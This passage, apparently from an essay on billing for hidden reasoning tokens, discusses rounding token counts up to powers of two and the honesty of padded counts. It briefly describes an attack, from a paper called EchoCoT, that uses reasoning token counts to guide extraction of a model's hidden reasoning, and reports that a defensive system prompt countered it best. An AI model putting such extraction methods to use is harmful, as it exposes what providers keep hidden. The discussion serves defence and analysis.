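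If the provider bills for the rounded count, some customers pay for tokens that the model never generated. When counts are rounded up to powers of two, a request with 2,100 reasoning tokens costs as much as one with 4,096. If lengths are again spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the provider could lower the price per token by about 28% and keep the same total revenue, but requests just above a step would still cost more than before. Publishing a flat price for each step would be more honest than presenting a padded count as exact. Customers would still find it harder to detect overcharging, which they can barely do now.

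Removing the counts avoids false precision but leaves customers with even less to check. It may also offer little protection. *EchoCoT* (2026) presents an attack that uses reasoning token counts to guide the extraction of hidden reasoning. It tested removing and distorting the counts, but found a defensive system prompt more effective.
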